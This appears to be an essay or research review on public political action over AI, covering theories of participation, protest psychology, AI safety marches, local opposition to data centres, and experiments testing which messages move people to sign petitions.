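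Small groups with a lot at stake have an easier time organizing. Suppose an AI bill would cost one company a billion dollars. The company could profitably spend millions to defeat it, even if its competitors spent nothing. If the same bill would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, its total value to the public would be $34 billion, but nobody would have more than $100 at stake. Olson's theory predicts that the company will hire lobbyists and the public won't act.

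Downs's and Olson's reasoning can be summarized in a formula. Let *B* be what a person would gain if her side won, *p* the chance that her own action decides whether it wins, and *C* what she gives up by acting. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* − *C* is greater than zero.

Ruth, the invented school office manager who forgot to sign her petition, might consider writing to her senator about the AI bill. The letter would take half an hour, which she values at $10, and the bill passing would be worth $100 to her. If her letter had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether the bill passed, *pB* would be $100 divided by 10 million, or a thousandth of a cent, and she would lose almost exactly $10 by writing. To break even, she would need a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome. Even if more fear led her to value the bill at $100,000, *pB* would be only one cent, still far less than the $10 her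 time is worth.

The sum predicts more inaction than actually occurs. Tens of millions of people vote in every US presidential election, although voting takes time and each person's chance of deciding the result is tiny. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, *D*, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. Critics complained that this rescued the theory but left it explaining very little, since anyone who votes must presumably have had enough *D*. Duty could still help explain why people vote more readily than they write to the Senate about AI, because many Americans learn from childhood that good citizens vote, and hardly any grow up thinking of such letters as a duty.

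### When other people's benefits count

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) keeps the calculation but drops the assumption that people care only about themselves. A voter who thinks one candidate would be better for the country may count the benefit to everyone else, even if she cares much less about each stranger than about herself. Although her chance of deciding the election is tiny, a huge number of people would benefit.

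In symbols, *B* becomes *B* + *αNb*, where *N* is the number of other people affected, *b* is the average benefit to each, and *α* is how much Ruth cares about a stranger's dollar compared with her own. The bill would bring 340 million people $100 each. If *α* is 1%, she values that at 0.01 × 340 million × $100, or $340 million. Multiplying by her 1 in 10 million chance gives $34, which is more than the $10 her letter costs, so she should write it.

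The result holds for countries of different sizes. In a larger country, a single vote is less likely to be decisive, roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but more people benefit if it is, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Free riding also becomes much less appealing if Ruth cares about the total benefit. She would get her own $100 whether or not she wrote, but her decision would then depend on how much her letter adds to the chance of everyone getting it.

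Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin later estimated *p* for the 2008 US presidential election. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, though in a few close states the chance was nearer 1 in 10 million. At those odds, voting is a waste of time for a selfish person but reasonable for someone who expects a big national benefit.

The argument could be stronger for AI, because a US law that prevented a global disaster would also benefit billions of people abroad who have no vote on it. But Ruth also needs to know that the bill would help. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it would do $100 of good per person and a 40% chance that it would do $100 of harm, perhaps by blocking useful medicines. The expected benefit then falls to a fifth of what it was, from $34 to $6.80, so she should save her $10. Reading about the bill might make her more confident, but,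 as Downs argued, reading takes time too.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan show that people who care about others can have good reason to act even when their chance of making a difference is tiny. It is unclear whether many people think this way, and few would multiply that chance by the benefit to others. Someone who hears that her letter has a 1 in 10 million chance of mattering will probably treat the chance as zero. If so, she will feel that writing is pointless even when, by her own values, it would be worth half an hour of her time.

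### How often does the public get its way?

A low sense of response efficacy is a mistake only if politicians respond to the public. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, gave the best-known reason to think they don't. They checked whether the government made each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years of US pollsters asking about it between 1981 and 2002. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income and affluent people and the positions of interest groups.

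Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well on their own, but had almost no relationship with it after accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. The system also favoured leaving things as they were. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

Other political scientists disputed how much this shows about who has power. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same proposals and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of them. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53% of the time compared with 47% for the middle class. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that when two groups' opinions are so similar, the statistical model can't reliably separate their influence and may understate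 that of average citizens. Gilens and Page could reply that the middle class may win mostly because it happens to agree with richer people, which would still give citizens little reason to think their own views count.

The critics are more convincing about how often ordinary people lose. But their figures don't disprove the bias towards leaving things as they are, which may matter more for AI. Although 86% of Americans favour independent safety standards, a law may not follow, particularly if AI companies lobby against it. People who doubt that public support alone will produce regulation are probably right.

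Experiments suggest that contacting politicians can influence how they vote. In a study by Daniel Bergan (2009), supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed a randomly chosen group of New Hampshire legislators, who were more likely to vote for it than legislators in the comparison group. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan with phone calls about a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) sent half of the state's House members poll results from their own districts on a proposal to spend a budget surplus. Those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents, which suggests that politicians sometimes go against the public because they don't know what it wants.

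The Michigan result allows a rough estimate of what one call might do. Suppose 50 calls produced the 12-point change. Each call would have changed one legislator's chance of voting yes by about a quarter of a percentage point. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that this legislator's vote decided the bill, a single call would have had roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of deciding it. That chance is still far too small to justify calling for purely selfish reasons, but about 250 times better than Ruth's odds with her senator. If Ohio were considering an AI bill, she might do more good by calling her state representative.

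The estimate may be too high for AI campaigns in some respects. These experiments were about state bills, on which many legislators may have had no firm view. A bill that threatened the profits of some of the world's richest companies would attract much more lobbying. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do, so one more call probably matters less.

The callers in Michigan had another advantage over Ruth. They didn't have to work out what to ask for or when to call, because an organised campaign had already chosen the bill and contacted people who might support it.

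## Who acts on AI, and over which issues?

The Americans who have organised most effectively over AI are people who don't want a data centre in their town. In 2026 they helped stop projects worth at least tens of billions of dollars. Marches about the danger AI poses to humanity have drawn hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand. Research on protest partly explains this difference. People tend to act when they belong to a group that has been wronged and that they think can win. Town residents often meet those conditions before a campaign starts, while people who worry about AI in general mostly don't.

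### Why anyone protests

Many people join pickets even though, by Mancur Olson's reasoning, each of them should stay at home and let colleagues do it. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), by the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, combines three explanations. A nurse whose hospital plans to cut night-shift pay may feel that the cut is unfair and be angry about it (perceived injustice). She may believe that nurses acting together can make the hospital back down (collective efficacy). Or she may think of herself as one of the nurses, so that staying at home would feel like deserting them (group identity).

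In their model, identity directly motivates people to act and also strengthens the other two motives. A nurse who works only days loses nothing from the cut, but if she thinks of the night nurses as "us", she can be angry on their behalf and is more likely to feel that there are enough nurses to win.

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears tested the model on 182 results from earlier research. Collective action had a correlation of .38 with identity, .35 with perceived injustice and .34 with efficacy. Each factor by itself therefore accounts for 12–14% of the variation in action (the square of its correlation). Felt anger predicted action better than an unemotional judgement that something was unfair. Identifying with a movement predicted it better than identifying with a social category such as women. Perceived injustice and efficacy predicted action on specific grievances, such as a rise in fees,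 better than action on long-standing disadvantages, such as discrimination, whereas identity predicted both.

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later analysed 403 samples with more than 120,000 people. They added a fourth motive, the conviction that something is morally wrong, and found that all four were associated with more collective action. Moral conviction could matter for AI because people can hold it without belonging to the injured group. For example, most British campaigners against the slave trade had never been enslaved.

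Both analyses included intentions to protest as well as actual protest, so the links with actual protest are probably weaker than these figures suggest. Taking part can also strengthen identity, rather than identity leading people to take part.

### Anger about AI

Anger has changed more than any other part of the model. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30% of US adults were angry about AI in summer 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. The 2026 survey drew its 5,154 respondents from an online panel that wasn't a random sample, so the true share could differ somewhat. The rise is harder to dismiss because the same project ran both surveys.

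Half of the respondents said they were worried, and 30% said they were angry. The 30% is probably a better guide to how many people might join a protest, because people usually need somebody to blame before they get angry, but not before they worry. Worry was almost as common among people who used AI every day (48%), so regular use doesn't seem to prevent it.

However, angry people may be angry at different things. An illustrator may blame AI companies for copying her drawings, and a man who can't reach a human at his bank may blame the bank. The model suggests that neither would join the other's campaign unless they saw themselves as victims of a shared wrong.

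Political parties could supply a shared identity. In the same surveys, the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. If Democrats come to see opposing AI as part of being a Democrat, more of them may act, but this could put off Republicans who agree with them. So far, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation.

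### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Many people think AI is dangerous for society but not for themselves. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 adults the same questions about society, the average American and themselves. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two answers.

| AI's effect on | High risk | High benefit |
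|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| The respondent personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

People were as likely to expect large benefits from AI for themselves as for society, so they don't seem to think it will leave them unaffected. Only the perceived risk falls as the question gets more personal. A little over half of the drop occurs between society and the average American. Some harms, such as a corrupted election, damage a country without falling on any one person. The rest occurs between the average American and the respondent, which looks like the common optimism of people who expect accidents to happen to others. Some respondents may be right, since an electrician probably faces less risk from AI than a translator.

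A personal stake isn't enough to make people act politically, so low personal risk doesn't fully explain inaction. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who think this way have a lot at stake, but they don't see the threat as an injustice to a group they belong to.

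A personal stake isn't strictly necessary either, since a day nurse can be angry on behalf of the night nurses. But "society" is a weak substitute for a profession or a town. Everyone belongs to it, including the people who run AI companies, so it has no obvious opponent. The people who see a high risk to society also have no party in common, since they made up 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans in the Wisconsin survey.

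### Looking for likely activists

The Seismic Foundation tried to find the people who would be easiest to mobilise. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In fifteen of the questions, respondents placed themselves on a scale between two opposed statements.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the foundation's analysts first combined questions that people tended to answer similarly, so that several questions on one theme wouldn't dominate the results. The analysts then assumed that the public consisted of overlapping clusters, each with its own typical answers, and estimated the probability that each person belonged to each cluster.

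Adding clusters makes such a model fit better even if the extra clusters mean nothing, so the analysts penalised complexity by looking for a low value of −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*. *L* measures how well the model fits the answers, *k* is the number of quantities it estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. With 10,000 respondents, log *n* is about 9.2, so an extra quantity is worth including only if it reduces the first term by more than 9.2. The analysts chose twenty clusters and placed each person in the most probable one.

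The foundation identified five clusters of people who were more inclined to take civic action and were either more concerned about AI or thought their jobs more exposed to it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they are very worried about their own jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. They also protest much more often than other citizens.

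"World Guardians" are slightly older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry more about future generations. 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, and they tend to vote and sign petitions. Their motive seems closer to the moral conviction that Agostini and van Zomeren added to the model than to a personal grievance. The foundation estimates that the two groups together contain 51 million people, which would be roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries.

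The analysis can't show that worry about AI makes these people act. The foundation chose the clusters partly because their members were already politically active, and someone who marches about wages or the climate may never march about AI. The clusters also aren't identities in the psychologists' sense, because nobody thinks of herself as a World Guardian or feels she would let the others down by staying home. A campaign could use the results to decide whom to contact first, but it would still have to give them a group to belong to.

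### Marches about AI safety

Few people have joined such a group. A London march in February 2026 drew an estimated 300 people. Warnings about rogue AI agents made the news that September. A "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a San Francisco technology conference on 17 September drew about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

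On 21 November, a bigger crowd marched from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street with PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the crowd at around 1,000. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reports only that hundreds took part. London's marches may be growing, but these estimates are too rough to show by how much.

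AI protests may be small partly because of who cares about AI safety. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." Many of them work on safety at AI companies, advise governments or write policy papers. They may identify strongly with the cause but see research as their way to serve it. A few others have gone much further than marching, including Michael Trazzi, who was frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest and went on a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

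Some specialists don't want a mass movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that crude slogans would take it over and that its wilder members would embarrass serious organisations. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Working behind the scenes won some rules, including transparency requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Donald Trump cancelled the order. The cancellation shows how easily a policy can disappear when few voters are ready to defend it, though it doesn't answer Leicht's worry about slogans.

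In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab researcher offers two more explanations. One is that people are more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, which is less convincing now that anger has risen. The other is that shocking events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. That fits September 2026, when there was alarming news about AI but very few local groups for frightened people to join.

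### Campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres do have local groups. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, found 142 groups in 24 states in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. By the end of March 2026, it had found 833 in 49 states (Data Center Watch, 2026). The number then levelled off, with 843 groups in the second quarter.

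It is harder to say how much data center development these groups have stopped, as the counts come from different trackers and cover different periods. Fortune (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports more projects in three months than in all of that year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell the following quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from another tracker, Relae. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses Heatmap's own survey of public records, officials and local media.

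| Period | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Fortune | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
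| July–September 2026 | Heatmap News | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Delaying a project achieves much less for opponents than cancelling it. In Data Center Watch's first report, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Both estimates for July to September cover projects that ended, but one is twice the other. Heatmap News thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. But a developer who gives up in one county may build in the next, so a cancellation doesn't always mean that less gets built.

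Opposition didn't necessarily stop every project, either. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Developers may also withdraw because they can't get enough electricity or money. Even so, public decisions ended at least 11 projects, more than the seven stopped for any of these reasons a year earlier.

Election results are better evidence because officials count the votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that favoured them. Nine of the 40 results were not binding. Six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way.

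These numbers still don't mean that a large share of Americans have campaigned. If each of the 843 groups had 50 active members, about 42,000 people would be involved, or roughly one adult in 6,000. A petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, which would be about one adult in 540 if every signer was an American adult. A campaign against a data centre can win with so few people because the developer needs permission from a small local body.

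### What residents have that marchers lack

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs approval from a council or planning board, and often a change in zoning, so its opponents win if officials refuse. A company that wants to train a more powerful AI model usually needs no comparable permission, so its opponents have to get a new law passed. Because the American political system favours the status quo, it helps people who object to a data centre and hurts people who want AI regulation.

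Residents also know whom to persuade and by when, because the board has a handful of named members and meets on a published date. Someone who wants to slow AI down might write to a senator, a regulator or a company, but writing is easier to put off when there is no set deadline.

One person's action is also much more likely to matter in a local dispute. Suppose Ruth, the school office manager in Ohio, finds a ban on data centres on her ballot. About 4,000 people in her township will vote, and support is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. That range covers 800 possible totals, and her vote would be decisive at only one of them, so her chance is about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 10 million for her letter to the senator. If she expects a data centre to cost her $1,000 in higher bills and lost house value, her vote is worth $1.25 to her, and voting on the ban takes only a few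 extra seconds because she is voting anyway. Ohio voters passed three complete bans and eight partial ones that day.

Ruth has known some of her neighbours for years, and they already share an identity as residents of the township. The residents include both Republicans and Democrats, which may be why the opposition has not divided neatly by party. In early 2026, politicians from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in a total of 14 states. A campaign about AI safety, by contrast, has to bring strangers together and persuade them that they are a group.

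Success can then raise collective efficacy, because residents of one town can read about a victory in the next. Heatmap News found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled. But residents can also read about defeats. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after people there voted against it.

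*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists local governments that restricted data centres before anyone had proposed one in their area. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, banned them until 2031 because its water supply was limited. Some of the others were responding to projects nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. The prospect of a data centre nearby may be enough to get people to act, even without a visible building site, especially once they have seen what happened to their neighbours.

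These advantages tend to occur together, so comparing the two kinds of campaign can't show which advantage matters most. The ability to block a permit probably matters a great deal to whether opponents win. Whether it gets them to their first meeting is less clear, since many may go because a friend asked them or because they are angry about their electricity bill.

### Are these people acting on AI at all?

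Many opponents of data centres would have objected just as strongly to a warehouse that used as much power and water. Data Center Watch's first report found that their reasons were mostly local, including utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said that "the people, the consumers of the utility" pay for infrastructure improvements, a complaint she could make whatever she thought of AI.

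However, only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centres live near one, according to Fortune (2026). Noise and lost views can't explain the opposition of the other 92%, although a distant data centre might still raise their electricity bills. Some of them may dislike AI or the companies behind it. But this figure describes people who state an opinion, and those who attend planning meetings may well live much closer.

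The reasons people give in public may also understate their concern about AI. A planning board can refuse a data center because of its effect on the water supply, but it can hardly refuse one because of what AI might one day do, so a resident who fears both has good reason to talk about water. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many people see AI as part of a wider system that works against them. Such people might not separate their anger about AI from their anger about bills.

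The objection is still mostly right. Without a survey that asks active opponents about their motives, the campaigns are weak evidence that concern about AI leads to action. They are much better evidence that Americans who rank AI low among national problems will organise when a nearby decision affects them. The campaigns also may not make AI safer, because companies can build elsewhere. Heatmap News expects the largest companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

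AI safety groups could try to recruit data-centre opponents, but the two sides don't always trust each other's arguments. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and cited data centres' water use as one point of disagreement. PauseAI US, by contrast, accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

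Environmental campaigners have already tried combining their cause with AI regulation. On 5 December 2026, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led a march through London to demand both AI regulation and a halt to data-centre expansion. Mills reports that hundreds of people came, so the broader demands had not yet drawn a noticeably larger crowd than PauseAI's two weeks earlier.

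## Which messages about AI get people to act?

Marches about AI's danger to humanity have drawn small crowds, and some researchers blame the message. In two tests that compared different harms from AI, extinction was the least effective at making people want to act. But a more popular subject isn't always enough. When economists showed people a warning about AI and jobs, the warning changed their opinions without making them more willing to sign a petition. The best evidence that a message can get people to sign petitions comes from short chatbot conversations about causes other than AI, which worked mainly on people who already agreed.

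### Picking the best and worst of four

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The researchers compared the messages using best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10 often doesn't reveal much, because generous people give nearly everything a high mark.

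The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. With 1,063 people and 15 questions each, every message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times would score (1,400 − 500) / 3,500, or about 0.26.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied the least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

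These scores rank the messages, but they can't show that any of them causes action. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 got people to sign petitions or none did. To test whether a message works at all, the study needed a comparison group that saw no message and a petition for people to sign, but it had neither. Respondents only predicted what would get them to act, and people are often wrong about what they will do.

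The ranking of themes also depends on very few messages. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme. The other two averaged about zero. Extinction's last place depends on three short messages, and better ones might have scored higher. People also saw the messages side by side, which rarely happens outside a survey. A warning about extinction may seem abstract next to one about children but hold someone's attention when read alone.

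### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested messages about AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, dated March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong forum post by a technology founder, describes the results. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

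Random assignment makes this a better test of cause and effect than best-worst scaling, but the post omits much of the information needed to judge it. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative to the best-performing harm. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The post also gives the share who signed only for the trial as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

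The groups may have been too small to show that clearly. The Lab planned for eight groups in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its proposal on the funding website Manifund. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. About a quarter of them signed, so a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

The post also misattributes to Trippenbach and colleagues the argument that extinction leaves no survivor to root for. They argued that people have no personal experience to relate extinction to. This error doesn't mean the trial's scores are wrong, but it is another reason not to rely on their details.

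The British and American rankings are more similar than they look, because environmental harm, which ranked first in Britain, wasn't one of the six American themes. Of the British scores in the post, jobs ranked above relationships and relationships above extinction. This is roughly the American order if relationships are matched with children. That match is poor, though, because a message about a teenager and a chatbot is likely to upset people more than one about adult friendships.

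The rankings could also differ because of the methods. The American participants compared one-sentence messages, while the British participants read about a harm at more length. A short message about jobs needs no explanation, but many people may not know how much water and electricity data centres use, so they may need to read more before it bothers them. Britain and the United States also differ in their politics and job markets. The writers may also have written some texts better than others. Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so its staff have a lot of practice at writing about the environment.

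According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more likely to act on harms that were happening now, and on harms to others they felt responsible for. The anger result fits earlier research on protest, but the researchers didn't randomly make some people angry, and people who are quick to get angry about companies may also be quick to sign petitions. The result also conflicts with professional advice in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, which recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and towards how people can design AI for the public good. Both could be right, since a message that helps people understand AI may be a poor way to get them to a protest.

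### A warning about jobs

Jobs did well in the American ranking, but a larger experiment is less encouraging for campaigners. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It randomly assigned them to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned that automation and AI would mean fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do some of both.

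Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how much each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
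|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention and to mention job losses as the reason. But they were no more willing to sign any petition, including the one to protect workers. Perhaps most of those who would sign such a petition were already worried about jobs. The politician's promise to act may also have reassured some readers that somebody was dealing with the problem.

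Only the balanced and optimistic statements reduced people's willingness to mobilise, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that making AI a political issue reduces it is too broad. People told to expect new jobs, or to wait and see, unsurprisingly became less keen to sign. The effect on opinions also didn't last. When the researchers recontacted 2,991 participants about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

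Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did, which may be the most useful result for campaigners. The researchers had wanted to offer the petition link straight after asking, but the polling company didn't allow it, so people had to answer more questions and then leave the survey for a public website. Some would have lost interest by then. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any statement changed how many people signed.

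### Conversations that got people to sign

If most people who intend to sign a petition never do, getting more of them to follow through could matter more than persuading anyone else. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, give the best evidence on this. They used AI chatbots to deliver messages about causes other than AI, so we can learn little from their work about what people think of AI. The petitions covered subjects such as child poverty, nuclear war and the treatment of pigs, and the one closest to AI opposed facial recognition.

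The researchers ran two experiments in Britain, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people. They randomly assigned most participants to talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition without telling them its aim. The rest talked to a chatbot about something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to updates from the organisation behind it. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

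The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, where about one in five people signed who otherwise wouldn't have. These are large effects for a brief conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that many had smaller effects, including some that used face-to-face canvassing.

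The second experiment also compared eight strategies. The table gives the three that increased signing most and the one that increased it least.

| What the researchers told the chatbot to do | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Use any mix of the other strategies | 23.7 points |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Lead the person from shared values to a specific pledge | 20.6 points |
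| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing what they thought of a petition, but the worst for getting them to sign it. It still raised signing by 16 points, so campaigners have reason to keep giving people information. In the first experiment, factual conversations changed attitudes much more than other conversations did, but raised signing by about as much (12 points compared with 13).

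Another strategy gave people evidence that individual actions have measurable results, which should raise response efficacy, the belief that acting would help. In experiments on fear messages, this kind of information made a real difference. Here it increased signing, but it wasn't in the top three. With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of a point or two could be chance, so the order in the middle of the ranking doesn't mean much.

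The strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was .18 across the eight strategies and .05 across 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation in the first experiment, and neither differs significantly from zero. But eight or 15 points are too few to measure a correlation well. With eight, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.6 to .8. The results for factual conversations are more convincing because each comes from a comparison between large groups of people.

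If the messages that persuade people aren't the ones that get them to act, tests that ask only how compelling people find a message may not identify the ones that lead to action. The best-worst ranking of AI messages may therefore be a good guide to what Americans find compelling but not to what would get them to sign.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and raised signing mostly among people who had. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison before the first experiment, but the result fits the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Supporters can't become much more favourable, but they may not have acted yet. Ruth, the Ohio school office manager who meant to sign an AI petition and forgot, was already a supporter, so a few minutes' conversation with the petition on the screen might have been enough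 to get her to sign.

A campaign would find this hard to copy. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, and few people would otherwise choose to spend seven minutes discussing a petition with one. Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people's attention may be a bigger problem than choosing the right strategy. A chatbot that hides its purpose would also be an awkward tool for a group that campaigns against manipulative AI. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is necessary, either, because it didn't compare the chatbot with a leaflet or a simple, friendly request to sign.

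The effect was smaller when the task took more work. In the first experiment, people could raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the increase wasn't statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Methods that get people to sign a petition may therefore do much less to get them to join a march.

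### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Another criticism of extinction warnings is that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines about AI wiping out humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

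The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

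This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction stories could still affect which problems institutions fund or regulators attend to. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which problems it covers, even if voters care about all of them.

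Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives results only for beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the extinction headlines got anyone to act.

### Does fear of death make people stop listening?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail partly because people don't want to think about dying. They rely on terror management theory, according to which people cope with knowing they will die by holding more tightly to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. A person who hears that AI could kill everyone might therefore become defensive and dismiss the warning. The researchers call their use of the theory "inferential" because they have no experiment showing that this happens with AI.

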